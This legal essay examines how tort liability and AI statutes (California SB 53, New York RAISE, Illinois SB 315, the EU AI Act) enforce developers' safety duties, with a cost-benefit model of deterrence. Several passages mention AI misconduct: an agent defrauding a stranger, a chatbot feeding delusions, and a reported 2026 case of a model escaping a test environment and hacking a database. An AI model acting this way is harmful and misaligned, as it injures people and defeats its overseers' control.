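# Liability after harm as a way to enforce AI developers' safety duties

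## Primary duties, secondary duties and enforcement after harm

Companies that develop AI systems have a legal duty to avoid injuring other people. In the United States and other common-law countries, the usual way to enforce such a duty is for the injured person to sue for damages under tort law, the law of civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. Officials have few rules that they could enforce against a developer before anyone is harmed. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls that kind of regulation "anemic" and expects tort law to do most of the governing until it improves. Whether the prospect of paying damages later makes a developer careful now depends partly on proof and money, and also on exactly what duty the developer owes and when that duty begins.

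In a hypothetical case, a company builds a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Its safety plan calls for testing how the chatbot handles dangerous drug combinations, but the company skips the test because the release date is close. Some weeks later, a user asks whether she can take two drugs together, and the chatbot answers that she can. She takes them and spends a month in hospital with liver damage. She sues, and the court finds that a reasonable company would have run the test and that the test would have exposed the fault. It orders the company to pay her $400,000.

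The company already had a duty to take reasonable care before it released anything. This is a primary duty, which governs conduct before anything has gone wrong. The company breached it by skipping the test. The duty to pay $400,000 is a secondary duty because it arises from that breach, and the company would not have owed the money if it had run the test. Under the law of negligence, however, nobody has a claim until somebody suffers damage. If a company skips the test and nobody is harmed, it has been just as careless, but no user can sue it.

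The English jurist John Austin gave the distinction its classic form in lectures that he delivered in London between 1828 and 1832. Austin, in *Lectures on Jurisprudence*, separated rights and duties that do not arise from any wrong, which he called primary, from "sanctioning" rights and duties, which arise directly and exclusively from wrongs. The lectures broke off before he reached the sanctioning part, so only his outline of it survives. The outline includes the right to satisfaction, which in the chatbot case means money for the injured user. It also includes a right to stop an impending wrong, through a court or otherwise, so even in Austin's scheme enforcement did not always have to wait for the injury. The textbook account of a tort, as the legal philosopher John Gardner (2005), in *Backwards and Forwards with Tort Law*, describes it, still starts from the breach of a primary obligation.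 (H. L. A. Hart's "primary and secondary rules", from the chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, are something else: his primary rules impose duties, including duties to pay damages, and his secondary rules confer powers, such as the power to legislate.)

### When a company that causes harm must pay

Negligence, the default standard, makes a company liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a developer owes this care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they are customers. Courts often treat violating a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and they give considerable weight to departures from industry practice. The chatbot company would therefore have a weaker defense if all its competitors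 ran the test it skipped.

Under strict liability, the company pays for harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this standard to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably join the list if models come to pose unusually large risks, but they add that courts are reluctant to extend the list.

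Products liability makes sellers liable for defective products. It combines strict rules with rules that closely resemble negligence, although it is often described simply as strict, and the mixture differs between US states. It applies to AI developers only if a court classifies their systems as products. As of 2024, there were few cases on whether software is a product, and courts had mostly declined to treat it as one unless it came inside a physical object.

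Strict liability is hard to fit into Austin's scheme. If a firm's explosives store blows up and injures its neighbours, one reading is that the firm has breached a primary duty not to injure them at all. Another is that the firm did nothing wrong, and the law makes it bear the cost of the accident because it created the risk. On the second reading, the payment looks like a charge for carrying on a lawful activity, and readers may be tempted to see damages for negligence the same way.

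### The company that budgets for damages

Suppose the chatbot company skipped the test on purpose because it calculated that testing would cost $3 million in delay, while not testing would probably cost about $1 million in damages. When the user sues, the company pays in full and on time. Did it buy permission to skip the test, or did it commit a wrong and then pay for it? Legal theorists have given at least four accounts of how the duty to take care relates to the duty to pay, and these bear on the answer in different ways.

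Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., a Massachusetts judge who later sat on the US Supreme Court, would have found the question rather empty. In *The Path of the Law*, a speech printed in 1897, he advised anyone who wants to know the law to look at it as a "bad man" does, who cares only about what the courts will do to him. To him, "a legal duty so called is nothing but a prediction" that a court will make him suffer if he acts in a certain way. He sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount. Someone who takes property under a statute that allows the taking pays its fair value, and so does someone who wrongfully takes goods that he can no longer return. Holmes could think of only two further disadvantages of the wrongful act, and he considered both minor. *Holmes's Path*, an article on the speech, describes the bad man's contract as an option to perform or to pay. By the same reasoning,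 the chatbot company had an option to test or to pay, and it chose the cheaper one.

Holmes's view of a duty as a prediction of payment describes well how a purely cost-minimising company thinks, and any prediction of how damages will affect such a company has to start there. It works less well as an account of what the company owes. *Duties and Damages* points out that if I have the option of breaking my contract, I would seem to have the option of not paying the damages either, so Holmes's approach yields no duty at all, not even a duty to perform or pay. A second problem matters more for AI. If a duty is a prediction of payment, it shrinks as payment becomes less likely, so a developer whose victims can never trace their injuries to its model owes them next to nothing.

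Holmes qualified his view by presenting the bad man as a device for studying law and denying that he was speaking as a cynic. He also granted that in a few cases it makes sense to say that civil liability imposes a duty. These are cases where a court issues an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something) and will imprison a defendant who ignores it.

Gardner starts from the reasons for the primary duty. The company had a reason to run the test, which was to protect the user's health. When it skipped the test and she fell ill, that reason remained. The company can no longer do what the reason originally required, but it can do the next best thing, which is to pay for her treatment and lost wages. Gardner calls this the continuity thesis. The abstract of *What is tort law for?* summarizes it as the view that wrongdoers should make good the losses they cause at least partly to mitigate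 their wrongs. On this view, budgeting for compensation does not entitle the company to skip the test. The company planned for the next best thing while intending not to do the best thing, and the money it set aside is evidence that it knew the difference. Critics have questioned whether the thesis gives the wrong itself enough of a role in justifying the duty to repair; *Wrongs, Remedies, and the Persistence of Reasons* (2023) defends it against them.

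Gardner's *What is Tort Law For?* accepts that deterring future torts is one purpose of tort law, alongside repair. He explores the thought that every resort to damages marks a partial failure, since it would have been better had nobody committed the tort. He also insists that rules about repair have to work, so a rule ordering wrongdoers to pay would fail by its own standard if it somehow led fewer of them to pay. He believes that liability does change behaviour, and describes many corporations and public bodies as almost pathologically anxious to avoid committing torts. This is an observation rather than a measurement, and he says that how well the deterrence hits its target is a matter for empirical research.

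Under the theory of civil recourse held by John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, two American tort scholars, a breach that injures someone gives her a power to demand redress from the wrongdoer through the courts, and she may choose whether to use it. Oman (2011), in *Why There is No Duty to Pay Damages*, defends a version of this theory using the rules about pleading, payment, settlement and judgments. In his reading, those rules let plaintiffs extract money from defendants without placing defendants under any duty to compensate. He sides with Frederick Pollock, an English jurist who argued against Holmes that the duty to keep a contract does not include paying damages. On this view, the chatbot company does not fulfil its duty of care by paying the user. It wronged her and exposed itself to a claim, and its reserve fund is money held against claims that may or may not come.

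In *Why Courts Make Orders (and What this Tells Us About Damages)*, Stephen Smith (2012) doubts that any duty to pay damages exists before a court orders payment. He calls damages orders "creative" because they create a new duty rather than confirm an existing one. On this account, the budgeting company owes the injured user nothing until judgment, but its breach is still not a permitted act. Smith objects to the rival view partly because it treats a wrong as just another event that makes someone owe money. He suggests that damages may work somewhat as retributive theorists think punishment works, by communicating that the defendant acted wrongly or by restoring a balance that the wrong upset.

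Gardner, in *Damages Without Duty*, disputes Smith's view that a wrongdoer, such as a developer whose system injures a user, has no duty to pay damages before judgment. Smith's best evidence is a rule about early payment. If the company sends the user a cheque before she sues, she can still sue and win, unless she accepted the money as a settlement. Sherwin (2012), in *On Smith's Duties, Liabilities, and Damages*, notes that Smith traces this rule to the old common-law writs. Smith infers that nobody could fulfil a duty to pay before judgment. Gardner replies that defendants fulfil it every day by settling. They need the victim's agreement, but plenty of duties need cooperation, such as keeping a promise to meet a friend for lunch. Gardner also sees a practical reason for the rule. If unilateral payments counted, companies could send small sums early and leave victims with little to gain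 from pressing the full claim.

Smith also objects that nobody knows the amount of damages before a court fixes it. Gardner accepts this but says that the court fixes the amount retroactively. He points out that in some jurisdictions, including the United Kingdom and British Columbia, interest on damages can run from the date of the wrong rather than the date of the judgment. This is decent evidence for his view, although a defender of Smith could answer that interest only compensates the victim for the wait.

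Suppose the company reads its chat logs and finds a second injured user, who does not know that the chatbot caused her illness. Gardner would say that the company already owes her money. Smith and Oman would say that it has wronged her but has no legal duty to pay her yet. Holmes's bad man would want to know how likely she is to find out. In an abstract published by the University of Queensland, Gardner distinguishes a modest view, that there is no duty to pay until someone has assessed the damages, from a radical view, that there is no duty even then. Under all of these theories, the company cannot be forced to pay unless the user sues.

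### Sanctions for harm and sanctions for breach

The duty to pay damages requires a victim, a loss, a court and a solvent defendant. If the user's pharmacist catches the mistake in time, there is no loss. If the user never connects her illness with the chatbot, she will not sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal bank login details from someone who never learns that AI was involved. If the company is bankrupt, a successful claimant can collect only what remains in its accounts. The company's duty to run the test applied equally in all these cases.

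Legislatures and courts can attach a sanction directly to the breach of a primary duty, without waiting for an injury. Where they have not, a follower of Holmes would say that the word "bound" is empty, since nothing happens to the company. This objection has some force, but managers and engineers who accept a duty may follow it even when they don't expect a lawsuit, and Holmes himself allowed that a good man finds reasons for his conduct in conscience.

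The main financial sanctions are compensatory damages, punitive damages and civil penalties. Compensatory damages make good the claimant's loss. Punitive damages go beyond the loss to punish and deter, and a company that deliberately chose to pay rather than test is an obvious candidate for them. A civil penalty is a fine paid to the state for breaking a rule, without a criminal conviction. A legislature can impose one for a skipped test, or only for a skipped test that led to an injury, so the term "civil penalty" does not specify what triggers the fine.

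| Sanction | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | Harm to a claimant, plus a breach of duty unless liability is strict | Pay the claimant for the loss |
| Punitive damages | Harm to a claimant, plus conduct bad enough to deserve punishment | Pay the claimant more than the loss |
| Civil penalty tied to harm | A breach of a rule that led to harm | Pay the state |
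| Civil penalty for non-compliance | The breach alone | Pay the state |
| Injunction | A breach that is under way or threatened | Act, or stop acting, as the court orders |

The common term "ex post" does not distinguish enforcement after a breach from enforcement after harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues use it for fines on companies that fail to comply with required safety practices. Such a fine comes after the breach, but it may come before anybody is hurt. Post-harm liability covers only damages and penalties imposed because harm has occurred.

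A company that faces only damages can skip a safety test and hope that nobody gets hurt, that nobody sues, or that nobody can prove the link. If the penalty is for skipping the test, it applies even if nobody is hurt or sues. The company can still hope that no official finds out, and a skipped test is often harder to detect than an injury because it leaves no trace outside the company unless an auditor, an inspector or an employee reveals it. Someone also has to specify the duty in advance, and a test required by a legislature may be designed for last year's models, whereas a court deciding a negligence case can ask what care was reasonable at the time. How courts set the amount of damages determines whether they work as a price for carelessness or as a punishment for it, a contrast that the legal economist Robert Cooter made central.

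The trigger matters for another reason when the duty is to investigate. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of tort liability can discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, at a time when the public depends heavily on them to discover those risks. A company that runs the drug-interaction test and files the bad result has created a document that a claimant could use against it. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after harm is inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, and calls for government bodies or credibly neutral experts with the power to check that developers are investigating risks properly. A penalty for failing to run the test would at least encourage testing, because the company could no longer avoid legal trouble by not looking.

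## The safety duties AI developers owe and the sanction behind each

No American statute on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) would have required the chatbot company to test for dangerous drug combinations. Legislators wrote those statutes for catastrophes, and one user's month in hospital falls far below their thresholds. Her claim depends on the general law of negligence, which applies to AI developers because it applies to everyone. The statutes mostly add procedural duties, which require a company to do something that supports safety, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident. A substantive duty, such as the duty of reasonable care, concerns how safe the company's conduct is.

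### How far the duty of reasonable care extends

Choi (2024) writes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that a court hearing a negligence claim would ask whether the people who built an AI system were careful enough in designing, testing, deploying and maintaining it. Ramakrishnan shows how much of a developer's work the duty of care covers. Suppose an employee steals a model's weights (the numbers from training, which are all a thief needs to run the model on his own computers) and uses the model to kill people. The company had a duty to guard that copy even though it never sold or released it. It would also have a duty to take care when sending the weights to a government laboratory for testing, or when choosing an outside firm to evaluate them.

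Courts sometimes refuse to hold a careless company liable for a crime that someone else later commits. They are more willing to impose liability when the criminal stole something dangerous from the company and severe harm was easy to foresee. In 2008, the Florida Supreme Court held that anyone who keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft by someone who would kill with it. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon seems reasonably comparable to anthrax, though no court has yet had to decide the question.

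The duty also covers models that a developer keeps for its own use. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a company uses an unreleased model to sell its other chatbots on message boards. The model encourages a psychotic man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. The brother can sue the company for negligence, even though he has never dealt with it.

How much care is reasonable is harder to say. Choi explains that following industry standards does not excuse a developer if the whole industry is too lax, but that courts would not expect it to adopt cutting-edge research that few practitioners use. He thinks the more lenient standard of customary care, which courts apply to doctors and lawyers, may suit AI better for now because AI practices are changing too fast for a jury to settle on one reasonable method. Under that standard, a doctor is liable only for departing from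 established practice, and following a respectable minority school is a defense. However, if every AI developer skipped drug-interaction tests, the same standard would protect them from liability for doing so.

### Losses that negligence does not cover

An owner tells an AI agent to keep his online shop profitable, and the agent defrauds a stranger to do so. The developer had carelessly failed to test the agent for this kind of behaviour. Under existing doctrine, the stranger probably has no negligence claim against the developer, because she lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. Ramakrishnan uses the term "remedial black-hole problem" for negligence law's failure to provide a remedy in some situations where almost everyone would think the developer should pay.

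An old rule bars recovery for "pure economic loss." In *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 New York case, a lender lost money after relying on an audit report that accountants had prepared carelessly. The court refused the lender's negligence claim because it had no contract or other special relationship with the accountants. The fraud victim is in the same position as the lender. Ramakrishnan compares her with someone who buys shares on the advice of an escaped parrot whose owner happens to be a famous trader. Most people would see a large difference between the parrot and the fraudulent agent, but that difference is irrelevant under the doctrine.

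Negligence law has a similar gap for emotional harm. If a chatbot talks to a child in a sexualised way and causes severe distress, the child can recover in negligence only in a few situations, such as when the child was in physical danger or saw a close relative carelessly killed. Selling somebody a product is rarely enough to make the seller liable for their distress. A New Jersey court held in 2011 that a restaurant owed no duty of care to vegetarians who were distressed after eating its meat-filled food.

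Companies can also be left without a remedy in tort law. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly breaks into a firm's online database without damaging anything, so the firm loses only what it spends on investigating and protecting itself. A human intruder might be breaking federal computer-crime law, but the firm could not recover that money through tort law. A similar incident happened in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's database.

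States differ in how much they restrict liability for pure economic loss and emotional harm. Choi notes that a minority of courts allow claims for pure economic loss when they can limit who may bring them. Professional malpractice cases are exempt from the rule against such claims, data-breach cases have often escaped it, and the restrictions on emotional harm have loosened somewhat. Ramakrishnan finds further support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let an outsider defrauded by an investment bank's employee sue the bank for careless supervision. A dissenting judge objected that this was an ordinary case of pure economic loss. The bank knew or should have known that this employee was a risk, but a developer would not always have such a warning.

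Some scholars would fill the gap by making developers liable for their models' wrongs, as employers are for their employees'. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work, because employers are liable only for acts within the scope of the job, and a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computer is not working for the developer. He would instead have courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it. The wording is deliberately narrow, since a general duty to avoid causing distress could make a developer liable for retiring a chatbot its users had grown attached to.

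This extension is sensible, but it is still a proposal. Ramakrishnan argues, among other things, that developers have promised governments to guard against such behaviour and so should not be able to deny responsibility for it. He concedes that this stretches the usual rule about promises, because a fraud victim has probably never heard of those promises.

California's 2025 companion-chatbot law, SB 243, lets a person injured by a violation sue the chatbot's operator for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

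### Whether a model is a product

American courts increasingly treat software as a product, though not consistently. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, one of the first major suits over a chatbot, a federal trial court in Florida held in 2025 that the chatbot was a product. A Missouri appeals court reached the same conclusion that year about Lyft's ride-hailing app. In 2023 a federal judge in California treated certain design features of social media platforms as products, while a California state court found that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims against them proceed. Ramakrishnan still considers the question unsettled. Choi questions whether AI systems are products, because teams manage and adjust them continuously after release, which makes them look more like services. He also worries that treating a model as a finished product would encourage developers to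 disclaim responsibility for what users do with it.

Whether a chatbot is legally a product matters less than the amount of argument about it might suggest. If it is, an injured user can argue that its design was defective, and in some states she can point to what an ordinary consumer would expect of it. In practice, a design claim often looks much like a negligence claim. Products liability also applies only to goods that somebody sells or commercially distributes, which excludes stolen weights, models used only inside the company, and models that a developer gives away for no commercial reason. Some of the worst harms that developers fear could come from such models.

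The European Union has settled the question by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still governs older products. Under the new directive, people can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive does not cap total compensation. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and gives no remedy for pure economic loss. The defrauded stranger would therefore do no better under it, but the distressed child might if a doctor diagnosed a psychological injury.

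In cases of either kind, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The section creates no new duty, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. Its practical effect is probably small. Choi already thought it unpersuasive to treat a model as an independent actor that breaks the chain of causation, and Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have argued instead that they took reasonable precautions.

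### State laws on frontier developers

Choi points out that a driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone may get a ticket but is not liable in negligence. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law that similarly penalizes frontier developers for violations even if no one is harmed. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026, and the other two states modelled their laws on it.

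SB 53, archived online in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of a few specified ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, or escaping human control.

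A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of its internal-use assessments, normally every three months. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it does so reasonably and in good faith.

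The duty to comply with the framework comes closest to a substantive duty, because a company that promises to withhold a dangerous model until it has working safeguards breaks the law if it releases the model without them. But the company chooses its own promises. It can keep them vague, and it can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California's act and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but neither legislature made a lack of due care punishable.

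Developers in California must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require that harm has already happened, so the theft of a model's weights does not qualify if nobody has yet been hurt. The same is true if a model escapes its developer's control and breaks into another company's database without injuring anyone, unless it also deceived its developer to get around controls or caused harm on a catastrophic scale. An early-warning system ought to cover the theft of a dangerous model before anyone uses it.

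The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents, publish basic information about the model and avoid misleading statements, but the act sets no penalty for failing to do so. Frontier developers of any size may not retaliate against employees responsible for handling critical safety risks who report a catastrophic danger, and an employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The act also leaves other legal duties and remedies intact, so a company that pays a penalty can still face a negligence claim from the people it injured.

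Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires a more detailed framework than California's law and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. The amendments give the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make rules and enforce the act. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The state's Attorney General can sue under the act, but injured people cannot (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*).

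Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, has the same penalty ceilings. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, points out in a comparison of these laws that the auditor checks whether the company wrote and followed its framework, not whether its models are safe. Companies must also file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in Illinois, and operating without one carries a separate penalty of $1,000 a day.

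### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further by making risk reduction itself a legal duty. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure, and track and report serious incidents. The category normally includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, but the European AI Office can add or exempt individual models.

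A Code of Practice sets out how a company can comply. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed its safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show that it complies by other adequate means. Signatories must set a security goal that covers at least insiders, non-state outside attackers, and models that try to copy themselves out. Before releasing a model in the EU, they must send the AI Office a report justifying why the model's risks are acceptable. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including the theft of weights even if no one has used the stolen model to cause harm, a case that California's reporting rule does not cover.

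Article 101 of the Act lets the European Commission fine such a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, a power that SB 53 does not give to Californian officials. The Commission could not use these powers until 2 August 2026, so it is too early to know how strictly it will use them. Fines go to public funds, and the Act gives an injured person no claim to damages, so she would have to sue under the product liability rules or her own country's fault-based liability law.

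### Bills that failed and bills still pending

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. For violations that caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, the maximum penalty would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost regardless of whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings. The act he signed a year later kept the emphasis on catastrophe but replaced the general duty of care with duties to publish, to report and to follow one's own plan.

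The European Commission also gave up a broader liability law, the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022. The directive would have let courts presume in some cases that an AI developer's fault caused the system's harmful output, which would have helped people suing over that fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on each member state's law.

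The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the United States Congress, would let people injured by AI systems sue developers under federal rules based on products liability. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article still describes it as a proposal. A federal law could also displace (pre-empt) the state statutes, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but it cannot repeal a state statute. METR's comparison, updated in late July 2026, treats the Californian act as in force and the other two as due to take effect.

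If Congress pre-empted only state statutes on frontier AI, injured people could still sue for negligence. If it also pre-empted negligence claims, developers would lose the only general safety duty they now owe in the United States, unless Congress supplied another. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a proposal Ramakrishnan cites, would combine pre-emption with a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users, which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce.

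### What the ceilings amount to

| Duty | Substantive or procedural | Owed to | Is harm needed for a sanction? | Who can enforce it | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care (US negligence law) | Substantive | Anyone foreseeably at risk | Yes, usually physical | The injured person | Full damages, plus punitive damages for the worst conduct; some states cap awards |
| Not to sell a defective product (US products liability) | Substantive | Users and others whom the product injures | Yes | The injured person | As for negligence |
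| Not to supply a defective product (EU directive, products marketed after 9 December 2026) | Substantive | Individuals | Yes | The injured person | Full compensation, with no ceiling in the directive |
| California SB 53 | Mostly procedural | The public | No, though most reportable incidents involve harm | Attorney General | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Mostly procedural | The public | No | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
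| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | Mostly procedural | The public | No | Attorney General; a state agency for missing disclosures | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for missing disclosures |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Both | The public | No | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The dollar ceilings can be compared with developers' revenue, though the figures for private AI companies are rough. They are often "run rates", meaning a recent rate of sales multiplied up to a year, rather than audited totals. A developer with revenue of $70 billion a year, a figure used only for illustration, would take in $1 million, California's maximum penalty, about every seven and a half minutes. At $20 billion a year, it would take 26 minutes. The penalty is tiny for the developer at either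 figure. Even for a company just above the $500 million threshold, the maximum is less than 18 hours of revenue.

A fine of 3 percent of turnover equals about 11 days of revenue, though small companies would face the €15 million figure instead. For a developer with $70 billion in turnover, the fine would be $2.1 billion, equal to 2,100 maximum penalties in California. The Commission must use the previous year's turnover, so a fast-growing company's maximum fine would be smaller than its current sales suggest. If the same developer had taken in $20 billion the year before, its maximum fine would be $600 million.

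A penalty can deter a company even if it is small compared with revenue, but it must be large compared with what the company saves by breaking the rule. Publishing a transparency report costs little, so the threat of a $1 million penalty and a public lawsuit may well be enough to make a developer publish one. Keeping a promise to delay a profitable model until its safeguards work could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a $1 million penalty adds almost no incentive to keep it. The Attorney General could count several violations, but would need hundreds for the total penalty to approach the cost of the delay.

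In the United States, the broad duty to act carefully can be enforced only after harm occurs, and often not even then for fraud and distress that fall into the remedial black hole. The state laws can punish a developer before harm, but their penalties are too small to enforce its most expensive promises, and California's do not apply to a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can fine or restrict a developer for failing to reduce a serious risk, even if no harm has occurred yet. This power covers American developers' models on the European market. For a model that a developer uses only inside its own offices in California, the main safeguards are the developer's own framework, a $1 million penalty for breaking it, and the prospect of a negligence suit if someone gets hurt.

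## How expected liability should change a developer's precautions

Economists have a standard model of how the chance of being sued after an injury should affect a company's spending on safety. It starts from the fact that a developer earns the profits from an AI system while other people bear much of the risk. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, calls this the core problem of frontier AI policy and proposes the textbook remedy for such a "negative externality", which is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it. A government can do that for carbon dioxide with a tax because economists can roughly estimate the damage per ton. Weil thinks a tax on AI risk would be hard to set because nobody can say how much risk a particular training decision adds. He would charge developers for injuries instead, because he expects these to be easier to trace to a company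 than climate damage is to an emitter.

### Weighing precautions against expected harm

Suppose the company with the medicines chatbot is preparing a new version for a chain of pharmacies. A serious fault would injure many customers and do $50 million of harm. Without safety tests, the chance of such a fault is 10 percent. Basic tests cost $0.3 million and cut the chance to 4 percent, while full tests cost $1 million and cut it to 1 percent.

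Let x be the amount the company spends on precautions, p(x) the chance of harm at that level of spending, and h the size of the harm. The total cost to society is

x + p(x)h

With no tests, the total cost of testing and expected harm is 10 percent of $50 million, or $5.0 million. It falls to $2.3 million with basic tests and $1.5 million with full tests, so full tests are the best option. Eliminating the last 1 percent of risk would not be worthwhile if it cost another $3 million, because it would prevent only $0.5 million of expected harm.

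The company pays for the tests itself, but it pays for the harm only if a victim sues and wins. Let q be the enforcement probability and D the damages. The company's expected cost is

x + q·p(x)·D

If q is 1 and D equals the harm, the company's cost is the same as society's, and it runs full tests. In practice q is lower, since some victims never learn what injured them and others cannot prove it. If q is one quarter, the company's expected costs are $1.25 million with no tests, $0.8 million with basic tests and $1.125 million with full tests, so it chooses basic tests. Full tests would cost another $0.7 million and prevent another $1.5 million of expected harm, but would reduce the company's expected damages by only $0.375 million.

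| | No tests | Basic tests | Full tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of precautions | $0 | $0.3 million | $1 million |
| Chance of harm | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| Total cost to society | $5.0 million | $2.3 million | **$1.5 million** |
| Company's cost, q = ¼, damages $50 million | $1.25 million | **$0.8 million** | $1.125 million |
| Company's cost, q = ¼, damages $200 million | $5.0 million | $2.3 million | **$1.5 million** |

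With damages of $50 million, the company skips testing altogether if q is below 10 percent, and it pays for full tests only if q is above about 47 percent. Doubling q from 15 to 30 percent would not change its choice.

A court can make up for weak enforcement by raising the damages. The company and society weigh every precaution in the same way if qD = h, which means that

D = h/q

With q at one quarter, damages should be four times the harm, or $200 million, and the company then chooses full tests. Versions of this rule go back to Beccaria and Bentham. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) use it to argue that courts should ordinarily award more than compensation if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Here, the court would add $150 million in punitive damages to $50 million in compensation. A company that behaved disgracefully but was certain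 to be caught would ordinarily owe only the $50 million, although they mention a separate argument for taking away the gains from malicious acts.

American courts instead look at how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is when they set punitive damages, and Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge the tension with their approach. Weil adds that punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which he thinks victims of AI could seldom prove, and that courts are reluctant to approve awards many times larger than the compensation. A court would also have to estimate q, which is difficult for AI because injuries that nobody traced to a model go uncounted.

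### Negligence and strict liability

The calculation so far assumes strict liability. Under negligence, if courts correctly treat full tests as reasonable care, a company that runs them spends $1 million and owes nothing more, even if harm still occurs. With certain enforcement, moving from basic to full tests cuts the company's expected cost from $2.3 million to $1.0 million under negligence, but only to $1.5 million under strict liability.

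The additional $0.5 million arises because a company just short of the legal standard is liable for all the harm, while one that meets it is liable for none. Negligence can therefore work with weaker enforcement than strict liability. The company chooses full tests once q is above 35 percent under negligence, compared with 47 percent under strict liability. If q is 25 percent, damages must be just over $70 million for the company to run full tests under negligence, and just over $93 million under strict liability.

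The jump can disappear, depending on how courts treat causation. Full tests would still have left a 1 percent chance of harm, so a company that stopped at basic tests can argue that a quarter of the expected harm would have happened anyway. If courts deduct that part, liability rises gradually from zero as care falls below the standard, and the enforcement needed for full tests goes back up to 47 percent. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, call this an incremental damage rule and explain that courts often use it when they know what harm would have occurred with proper care. When courts can only estimate probabilities, they sometimes make the careless defendant pay for all the harm.

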